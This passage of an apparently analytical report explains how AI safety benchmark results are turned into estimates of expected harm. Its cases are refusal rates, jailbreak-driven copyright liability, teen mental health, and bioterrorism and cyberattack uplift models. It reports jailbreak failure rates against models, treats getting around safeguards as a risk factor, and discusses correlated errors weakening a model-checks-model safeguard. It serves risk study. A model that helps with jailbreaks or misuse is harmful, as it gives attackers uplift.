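One minus the refusal rate can overstate the rate of harmful answers. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, an AI judge gives 0 for detailed help, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive reply and 1 for a refusal, and the refusal rate counts only scores of 1. Some of the replies counted as failures are therefore too vague to help anybody. The prompts also differ from ordinary requests. A language model wrote most of them, with human editing, and the instructions called for a clearly risky intention. Real users are often less explicit, which could make a model more likely to comply.

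The self-harm estimate also depends on very few failures. Every self-harm refusal rate in the results is a multiple of one ninetieth, which suggests that the category has 90 prompts and that Claude 3 Haiku failed on two. With two failures in 90, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 7.8%, so the estimate of 11 replies per million could be from 1 to 39. Claude 3 Sonnet refused all the self-harm prompts and gets an estimate of zero, although its true failure rate could be a few percent.

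A different benchmark might give different rates for the same model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares harm benchmarks that take their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies but use different prompts, judges and scoring thresholds. It warns that scores may partly reflect these procedures instead of the model's behavior. The models in the example are also old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now covers 66 models, up from 22 in the original paper.

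The prevalences are even less certain than the refusal rates. The WildChat paper acknowledges that its log may contain more toxic conversations than ordinary use does. It compares the log with ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share, in which sexual content makes up 0.08% and violence 0.06%. With those prevalences, Claude 3 Haiku would give 155 unrefused sexual replies per million queries and 91 violent ones. That is a ratio of 1.7, compared with nearly ten using WildChat's prevalences.

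A third collection, *sharetrawl*, covers several chatbot platforms and contains 1,921 conversations flagged for sexual content, 783 for self-harm and 503 for violence. Self-harm is therefore more common than violence in this collection, whereas in WildChat it is about one-sixteenth as common as violence. Rates also differ between platforms, with 4.1% of ChatGPT conversations and 10.4% of Grok conversations flagged in any category. An analyst should therefore use logs from the platform being assessed wherever they exist.

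WildChat also allows a rough test of the formula because it contains the chatbot's replies, from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, as well as the requests. For the four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the results, the formula predicts that 3.3% to 4.4% of replies will be unrefused risky content. The creators' check flagged 5.18% of the actual replies. The prediction is fairly close, but some errors may cancel out, since the benchmark counts evasive replies as failures and the check covers more than four categories. The formula seems to give the right order of magnitude for the people in the log, but ShareGPT shows that it could be far off for others.

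Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks either report such adjusted frequencies or sample their prompts in proportion to real use. Proportional sampling would work badly for rare dangers. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts with the same mix as WildChat would have about 59 sexual prompts and, on average, 0.5 prompts about self-harm. Testing each category thoroughly and then weighting the results by real use gives a more precise estimate for the same number of prompts.

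### The copyright estimate

The second estimate goes beyond the bad reply to a payment in dollars. It asks how much a chatbot company should expect to pay each year because users get the model to reproduce copyrighted material. The users in question rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The calculation multiplies five inputs:

| Input | Value | What the figure counts | What the estimate needs |
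|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | An assumed 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each | Queries on the actual platform |
| Relevant queries | 1% | WildChat conversations with one of seven known jailbreaks | Queries that use a jailbreak to get copyrighted material |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's failures on test requests with jailbreaks | Failures on real requests of this kind |
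| Enforcement | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits per takedown notice | Payments per infringing reply |
| Damages | $31,591 | Log-scale mean of 202 court awards | Average payment |

On this platform, the model would fail on 219 of the 36,500 relevant queries a year. At an enforcement rate of 0.2%, those failures would lead to 0.44 payments a year, or about one every two years and three months. Multiplying that rate by the damages gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round every input to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000. They call this a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation meant to find the right order of magnitude, and say it is not ready for real deployment.

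Only the failure rate comes from a direct test of the behavior, and it varies greatly with how the tester asks. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo failed on 3% of copyright tasks when testers simply asked for the material, 0.6% when they used jailbreaks written by people, and 12% when they used an automated attack that keeps refining its prompts. The 0.6% rate fits an estimate that covers only jailbreaks, but many people who want a song lyric or a newspaper article would probably just ask. If the relevant 1% of queries were plain requests, the expected cost would be about $69,000.

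Yu and colleagues say that no reliable estimate exists of how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they use the share for all jailbreaks as the share of relevant queries. That figure is based on *WildChat*, which counts 9,845 conversations containing one of seven popular jailbreak prompts. Several of these prompts are for writing erotica, and *WildChat* identifies none of them as a way to get copyrighted text. If one in 20 jailbreaks concerned copyright, the expected cost would fall to about $700. The count is also of conversations, while the estimate needs a share of queries.

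The enforcement rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Yu and colleagues calculate it by dividing the 3,944 federal copyright lawsuits filed in 2016 by the roughly 2 million takedown notices a year in the Lumen Database, an archive of requests to remove online material. But people send notices only after finding a copy online, and most chatbot replies stay in private conversations. If copyright owners discovered one in 100 infringing replies, the expected cost would be $140. A lawsuit can also end without any payment.

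The damages figure, by contrast, makes the estimated cost too low. It is the mean of the awards on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. Expected cost should be calculated from the ordinary average, which a few huge awards push up. Yu and colleagues report that awards two standard deviations below and above the log-scale mean are about $345 and $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with that spread, the ordinary average is about $406,000, nearly 13 times the figure they use, and the expected cost would be about $178,000 a year.

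The formula is also unreliable at larger scale. Its result grows in proportion to the number of queries, so a platform with 100 million daily users would expect to pay about $1.4 billion a year. That total implies some 44,000 payments, 11 times the number of copyright lawsuits filed in all US federal courts in 2016. Copyright owners would more likely combine their claims into a few large cases, which would change both the enforcement rate and the size of each payment. An estimate for a large platform therefore needs to model such cases rather than just increase the number in the first row.

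Even a perfect version of this estimate would measure the company's liability instead of the harm to authors. It assigns a cost to fewer than one of the 219 infringing replies. If the other replies replaced sales of a book, the estimate would omit the author's loss. Estimating that loss would require the number of sales lost per reply and a baseline for how many readers would have found a free copy elsewhere.

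Some safety researchers reject this kind of multiplication for AI. Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's argument that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software, which a chain of separate probabilities can miss. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, yet engineers in those fields still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. In the copyright case, replacing one doubtful input at a time gives results ranging from $140 to $178,000, so the calculation does not establish even the order of magnitude. It is more useful for deciding what to measure next, starting with how often copyright owners discover an infringing reply.

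### The adolescent mental-health estimate

The third estimate compares newer models by the burden they place on adolescents' mental health. Yu and colleagues cite surveys of students' health and teenagers' chatbot use, and clinical scales for rating young people's needs and therapists' competence. In their results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol places 14 times as much burden on adolescents as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 does.

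That ratio does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gives worse answers. The estimated burden also depends on how many teenagers use each platform, and the shares are 59% for OpenAI's and 3% for Anthropic's. Dividing by the share removes this difference:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total burden (Claude Sonnet 5 = 1) | 14 | 1 |
| Platform share | 59% | 3% |
| Burden per percentage point of share | 0.24 | 0.33 |

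The shares differ by a factor of about 20 but the totals by only 14, so the estimated burden of GPT-5.6 Sol is about 29% lower for the same amount of use. If teenagers have the same number of conversations on each platform, the estimated burden per conversation is also about 29% lower.

The row for Google's Gemini lists a share of 10%, but its total fits a share of 23%. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of American teenagers, which Yu and colleagues cite, found that 23% used Gemini, so the total is probably right and the 10% a misprint. In that case, dividing the total by the printed share would overestimate Gemini's burden per conversation by a factor of 2.3. If the share were 10%, the total would be 2.3 times too high.

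Harm depends on the number of conversations, but survey figures like these count only users. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. ChatGPT's 59% and Gemini's 23% add up to 82%, which exceeds 64% by 18 points, so at least 18% of teenagers must use both. These teenagers count fully toward each platform's share, even if they rarely use one of the two. If ChatGPT's users had twice as many conversations each as Claude's, the true ratio of the totals would be 28 instead of 14, but the per-conversation comparison of the two models would stay the same.

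Only some of these conversations concern mental health. Netsafe's *Generative AI Report* (2026), from New Zealand's online safety organization, found that 30% of 1,202 young people had used AI for advice or emotional support. The two surveys cover different countries, but together they suggest counting every teenage user as exposed could double the estimate. The ratio between two models would stay the same if their users were equally likely to seek support, but not if teenagers preferred one chatbot for personal problems and another for homework.

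### Total harm and harm per use

Total harm is the right number for setting priorities. Suppose a regulator has time to work with only one of the two companies. Reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's burden by 10% would remove 1.4 units, which is more than Claude Sonnet 5's whole burden of 1. If improvements are about equally difficult, the regulator should choose the company behind GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model's estimated burden per use is lower.

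Someone choosing a model needs to know the harm per use. Claude's total burden is small because it has few users. If the estimate is right, a school that switched its students from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Sonnet 5 because of the 14-fold difference in total burden would raise its own expected burden by about 40%. If all of ChatGPT's teenage users switched, their burden would rise from 14 units to almost 20.

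The copyright estimate can also be expressed as a total or per query. A cost of $14,000 on 3.65 million queries is about 0.4 cents per query, and the formula gives the same cost per query for the platform with 100 million daily users. The larger platform's total of $1.4 billion matters to its insurer or to a court deciding where to look first, but it does not show that the larger company's model is more likely to copy a text when someone asks.

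Harm per use still depends on who the users are, as in the example of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B with the school that blocked sexual requests. Similarly, if teenagers in crisis tend to choose one of two mental health chatbots, that one will have more harmful conversations per user even if both respond equally well. A clinic or school should therefore compare the models on the kinds of conversation its own users have. It should also compare them with the alternatives, such as talking to a counselor or to nobody.

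## Estimates of catastrophic misuse from capability tests

When someone deliberately misuses a model, the harm comes from the model succeeding at a task, so the relevant tests measure capability rather than errors. For example, a more capable model gives more dangerous help to a criminal planning a cyberattack. Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with using existing means such as a search engine or an older model. A model that only repeats what anyone can find online provides almost no uplift, even if it never refuses a dangerous question.

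Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 12%, the expected loss rises by $10 million to $60 million. Easier attacks may also attract more attackers. With 150 attacks a year, the expected loss would be $90 million, which is $40 million more than without the model. A capability test can at best measure the change in the success rate. Analysts have to find the other numbers elsewhere, and for catastrophes that have never happened they rely heavily on expert judgment.

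### Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts a test result into expected deaths from attempts to start an epidemic. The attackers are individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organization. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so the total biological risk would be higher.

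The model multiplies six parameters. Four of them differ between groups of people:

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of success in the laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of then overcoming practical obstacles, such as detection | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

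The other two are the same for everyone. A release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people.

Multiplying the first three rows gives 19,500 PhDs, 52,000 graduates and 26,000 others who could carry out such an attack. Applying the fourth row to these numbers gives 0.0077 capable attempts a year, or about one every 130 years. If each attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15%, which matches Righetti's result. Multiplying by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year. Righetti's published figure is 2,000 because it is the median of many simulated results.

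Righetti then supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomized trial, the AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology procedure within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates with AI help write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams that had only the internet scored 3.5. The table gives 90% ranges, and the estimates assume no new safeguards.

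| | Without the AI | With an AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti values each of the 12,000 additional deaths at about $8.75 million, based on US government guidance. This gives about $105 billion a year, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. The figure counts only deaths. If AI also helped people identify new dangerous viruses, the estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year, or about $440 billion in added harm. The probability of an epidemic would rise only to 1.3%, and most of the extra deaths come from assuming that each epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

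### How much of the increase the test explains

The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes that Righetti makes to the model, the rise in graduates' success from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that the AI would double the success rate of PhDs and raise that of other people to 1%. Finally, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts by graduates and others, because people may be more willing to try something that is likely to work. Making these changes one after another with the central values shows how much each contributes:

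| Inputs changed so far | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success of PhDs and others | 0.68% |
| Willingness of graduates and others to try | 1.13% |

In this order, the measured result accounts for about a third of the increase. The largest part comes from greater willingness to attack, which no laboratory trial can measure. It is reasonable to assume that willingness rises somewhat, but the size of the assumed rise affects the result more than Righetti's headline condition of 10 percentage points suggests.

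The planning test does not change any number in the calculation. The few graduates who could succeed in the laboratory today are unusually able, so they would probably handle practical obstacles well too. If AI helped many graduates of ordinary ability do the same laboratory work, the average chance of overcoming those obstacles would fall. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this drop and leaves the rate at 26%. An AI that passed only the laboratory test would therefore add less risk than one that passed both.

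The trial's length may also exaggerate the effect. Righetti estimates that only 32% of people who put one month into such a project would still be working on it after three. If only those people gained the 10 points, graduates' success would rise to about 4%, and the final probability would be 0.70% instead of 1.13%. This correction is rough, because people who kept trying for a year might gain more than 10 points.

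### The review by experts and forecasters

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting events, to review the model. Participants were advised to spend about five hours on it. They gave their own ranges for each parameter, saw the model's resulting estimates, and then made final estimates that could differ from them. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's reasons.

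The reviewers' median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year without the AI to 8,000 with it (90% range 550 to 250,000). Their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The six experts' median estimates were 5,000 deaths without the AI and 7,000 with it. The difference between the medians is therefore 12,000 deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. At $8.75 million per death, the added harm would be about $105 billion, $53 billion or $18 billion.

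These medians are close compared with the width of the ranges, as Righetti emphasizes. But the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Individual answers also varied widely, and for some parameters one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Developers more often have benchmark scores than results from laboratory trials. No data show how these scores translate into successful attacks, so researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates and ranges from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to one step of a cyberattack against a large company. Specialists estimated the chance that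 a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI could solve.

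The study followed the IDEA protocol, named after its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the material alone and writes down a first estimate with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts look at one another's estimates and talk about the differences. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, final estimate.
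4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

Having experts write a first estimate before the discussion makes it harder for one confident speaker to set everyone's answer. The discussion can still change estimates a lot. For the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%.

Overall, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts worked in two separate groups, and averaging the published final estimates shows that the groups moved apart as the tasks got harder:

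| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that puzzles are isolated problems, while real attacks involve many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. If the other factors stayed the same, the expected loss from such attacks would be 2.3 times as high under group A's last estimate and 1.3 times as high under group B's.

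Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials that compare people with and without AI. Their numbers are tentative. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread a question. The experts had 15 minutes per task, and some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

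### From benchmark scores to annual losses

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues, also at SaferAI, extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected annual loss is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

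One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, here from small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, the estimate is

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers checked this baseline against known payments. It implies that these 10 groups of 10 people together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, and that the remaining costs are victims' recovery costs. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in this trade would collect $600 million a year. The data company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The baseline is therefore plausible, but this comparison does not test the estimates of uplift.

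The researchers added the effect of AI using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each depend on those that feed into it. Its input is the difficulty of the hardest task the AI can solve on either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. That difficulty changes the probable number of attackers, the damage and the chance of success at each step of the attack. A computer then repeatedly draws random values for all the quantities and multiplies them, which produces a range of possible losses.

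For the network's ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented expert profiles and used its estimates.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where AI can write convincing personalized messages. In most scenarios, an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks would increase the expected loss further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained the increases across scenarios.

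The simulated experts are the weakest part of the method. In the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare them with human experts, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, these differences compound, and in some cases the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large.

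The simulated experts also estimated that AI would reduce losses from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. They argued that current tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the method calculates the average as

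average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 100, with a most likely value of 10 and an average of 23. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 0 and 20, the average falls to 10. The estimated loss then drops by more than half, even though the best guess hasn't changed. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

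For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts estimated a most likely annual loss of $103 million with AI, compared with a baseline of $102 million. The 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. With an AI that solves every benchmark task, the most likely loss was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Both ranges are much wider than the estimated increase in loss from AI.

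The estimates also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting around a model's safeguards. That factor should apply only to the uplift, because attackers without access can still succeed by other means. If AI raises the chance of success at one step from 25% to 50% but only a fifth of groups can get access, the average chance across all groups is 30%.

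### The dispute over quantifying rare attacks

Experts have argued for years about whether to estimate the risk of terrorism with numbers at all. One objection is that there are too few events to check the estimates. The chance of ten years without an epidemic attack is 98.5% if the annual probability is 0.15%, and still 90% if it is 1.05%, so ten years without an attack would barely help anyone decide which estimate is right.

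The record of attempts is also incomplete, because police do not publish every plot they stop. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public rate. If the rate of epidemic attempts were underestimated by the same factor, the baseline probability would rise from 0.15% to about 4.5%.

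Attackers also adapt, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. Terrorists copy one another and change methods after a striking event, so attacks tend to come in waves. In cybercrime, attackers, defenders and police constantly respond to one another. The average ransom in a survey by the security company Sophos fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. A fixed probability of attack cannot describe such behavior. An analyst can adjust the probability by hand, as Righetti did by doubling people's willingness to try, but has little evidence for how large the adjustment should be.

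Experts disagree so much that the choice of expert can determine the estimate. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Some risk researchers therefore recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which numbers support a written analysis of the threat but do not replace it.

Righetti accepts much of this criticism and says that some of the uncertainty may never go away. But governments and companies have to decide about safeguards anyway, and a simple model shows which assumptions a decision depends on. In Righetti's model, the evidence is strongest for the number of people with the necessary education and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would attempt an attack and whether a released virus would spread. Someone who rejects the estimate of 14,000 deaths can change one of these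 inputs in an online version of the model and see how much the result changes.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to disprove than verbal ones. Nobody can test a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in annual damage and recorded losses do not change, its authors have to revise it.

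This reply is convincing for common cyberattacks, which cause losses every year, so a large error would soon show. It does not work for an epidemic attack, because even a sevenfold error in the probability could go unnoticed for decades. Researchers can still test parts of the epidemic model, especially with laboratory trials of uplift, but they would have to estimate the rate of attempts largely by judgment. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyber models for now. They suggest using the models to compare risks and decide which defenses to strengthen first.

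## What happens when uncertain factors are multiplied

The epidemic and ransomware estimates have wide ranges because every uncertain factor adds to the uncertainty of the product. Estimates of everyday harm are uncertain for the same reason, but many of them multiply single numbers and give no range. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report even the first factor, the error rate, without confidence intervals.

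### How errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies six factors, and an analyst is 90% sure that each lies between a third of its best guess and three times that guess. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, give a rule for this case, written for the European Food Safety Authority. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The analyst then squares the uncertainties of the logarithms, adds them and takes the square root. For six equal factors this gives

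uncertainty of the product = 3^√6 ≈ 15

An estimate of 100 injuries a year therefore has a 90% range from about 7 to about 1,500. The rule is exact if every factor is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and approximate otherwise.

If all six factors are three times too high, the product is 3⁶ = 729 times too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six factors exceed their upper limits is one in 64 million. But errors are often correlated. Experts who overestimate the skill of criminals may also overestimate their number and the damage they do. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.3, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 70, compared with 15 for independent errors. Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

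The uncertainty in the answers from Righetti's reviewers grows along the chain. Their typical range spans about a factor of ten for the number of people capable of an attack, a factor of 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

When a model passes every test, its measured error rate is zero, and so is any expected harm calculated from it. The true rate may still be well above zero. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

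p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 tests, p is 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 0.37% for 1,000 tests.

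The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 items are 50 situations, each worded 20 ways, and the model handles every wording of a situation alike. There are only 50 separate tests, and the bound rises to 5.8%, or 58,000 failures a day. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, and the broadest also counts gibberish and any reply that does not refuse.

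Larger tests help, but a model often answers far more questions in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model can therefore pass its tests and still fail in use, even when users ask exactly the same kinds of questions. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. If users have a million conversations a day, it would occur about once every ten days.

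Researchers can measure rare failures more efficiently by making them more likely and then correcting the estimate for the increase. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value for 30 of 35 targets. Each of these targets had at least five observed failures to check against, so the result is weaker evidence about failures too rare for anyone to have observed. Nazeri and colleagues steer a model toward harmful replies to a given prompt and add up the probabilities of the replies they find. The sum is a lower bound on the risk, so it cannot show that the risk is small.

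### Mean and median

Expected harm is a mean, which can be far from the typical outcome. If there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in a year and otherwise no loss, the median loss is zero and the mean is $10 million. An insurer that set its annual premium at the median would collect nothing to cover the possible loss.

For a lognormal quantity, the mean depends on the median and on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

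mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year with an AI that passes both tests is a median, as is the baseline of 2,000. The 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the estimate with AI corresponds to a σ of about 1.68. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 58,000, four times the median. The same calculation gives a mean of about 8,000 for the baseline. The AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, and the added harm would be about $440 billion instead of $105 billion.

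The lognormal fit is only approximate. A lognormal distribution with that 90% range would have a median of 19,000, not 14,000, and a mean of about 79,000. Calculating the exact mean would require the simulated results, but any distribution with this shape has a mean well above its median.

Mixing medians and means also explains why the baseline factors multiply to more than the printed 2,000 deaths. Righetti gives the annual probability of an epidemic as a median, 0.15%, but the death toll of 2.5 million as a "range mean" between 0.1 million and 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that 90% range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so 2.5 million is close to the mean.

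| Probability of an epidemic | Deaths per epidemic | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.15% | Median, 1 million | 1,500 |
| Median, 0.15% | Mean, 2.5 million | 3,750 |
| Mean, about 0.35% | Mean, 2.5 million | About 9,000 |

The printed 2,000 is close to the product of the two medians. The 3,750 combines a median with a mean, so it is neither the median nor the mean of the result. If the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the product, which is about 9,000 here. This is close to the 8,000 calculated from the range of deaths.

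### Damages with heavy tails

Some kinds of damage vary so much that even the mean is unstable. Suppose every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and the chance of exceeding a given toll falls only tenfold each time the toll rises a hundredfold. One epidemic in ten then kills more than a million people, and one in 100 kills more than 100 million. This is a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean. The average toll of past epidemics does not settle as records accumulate, because eventually a new epidemic kills more people than all the earlier ones combined. With ten times as many epidemics on record, the average is typically about ten times as high.

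Real damage has an upper limit, and the mean depends on where the analyst sets it. In this example, the mean is about 2 million deaths if no epidemic can kill more than 100 million people, and about 18 million if the limit is the world's population of roughly 8 billion. Averages based on historical data also depend on the largest events. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Including events that nobody has seen in modern times therefore raises expected harm by a factor of two or more.

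Tail measures describe the worst outcomes separately. One such measure, the average over the worst 5%, which *SHARP* reports for chatbot answers, is infinite whenever the overall mean is infinite, so it does not solve this problem. The probability of exceeding a fixed toll is more stable. In the example, the chance that an epidemic kills more than a million people is 10% for any upper limit above a million. But that probability alone does not show how far above a million the death toll could go.

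### Failures that strike all users at once

Suppose a million people each ask a model one question a day, and it answers one question in 1,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people receive a wrong answer each day, and the number is rarely below 900 or above 1,100. Now suppose the model is always right except on one day in 1,000, when a faulty update makes it wrong for everyone. The average is still 1,000 wrong answers a day, but in 69% of years no one receives a wrong answer, and in most of the other years there is a single day when all million people do.

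Suppose one AI system gives 1,000 wrong answers every day, while another gives a million on one day in every 1,000 and none on the other days. Both average 1,000 errors a day, but their expected harm is equal only if a million simultaneous errors do a million times as much harm as one. If each error makes someone ill, hospitals can treat 10,000 such patients a day, and every further case does twice as much harm, the bad day does as much harm as 1.99 million ordinary cases. The second system's expected daily harm is then equivalent to 1,990 ordinary cases, not 1,000. An analyst who multiplied the average number of errors by the harm of an ordinary case would miss almost half of it.

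An average can also hide repeated harm to the same people. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject a suitable applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates such a job market. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared model can look like the best choice for each employer and still leave society worse off.

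Correlated errors also weaken safeguards in which one model checks another. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25%. With correlation ρ, the share is

both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.4, this is 2.15%, nearly nine times as high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.40 between the errors of different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model. At 0.68, ten copies carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

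*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would appear even if the models were not similar, because good forecasters who work independently are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. A checker from another company is probably better than a second copy of the same model, but analysts should measure how often the model and its checker fail together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

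### Differences between tests and use

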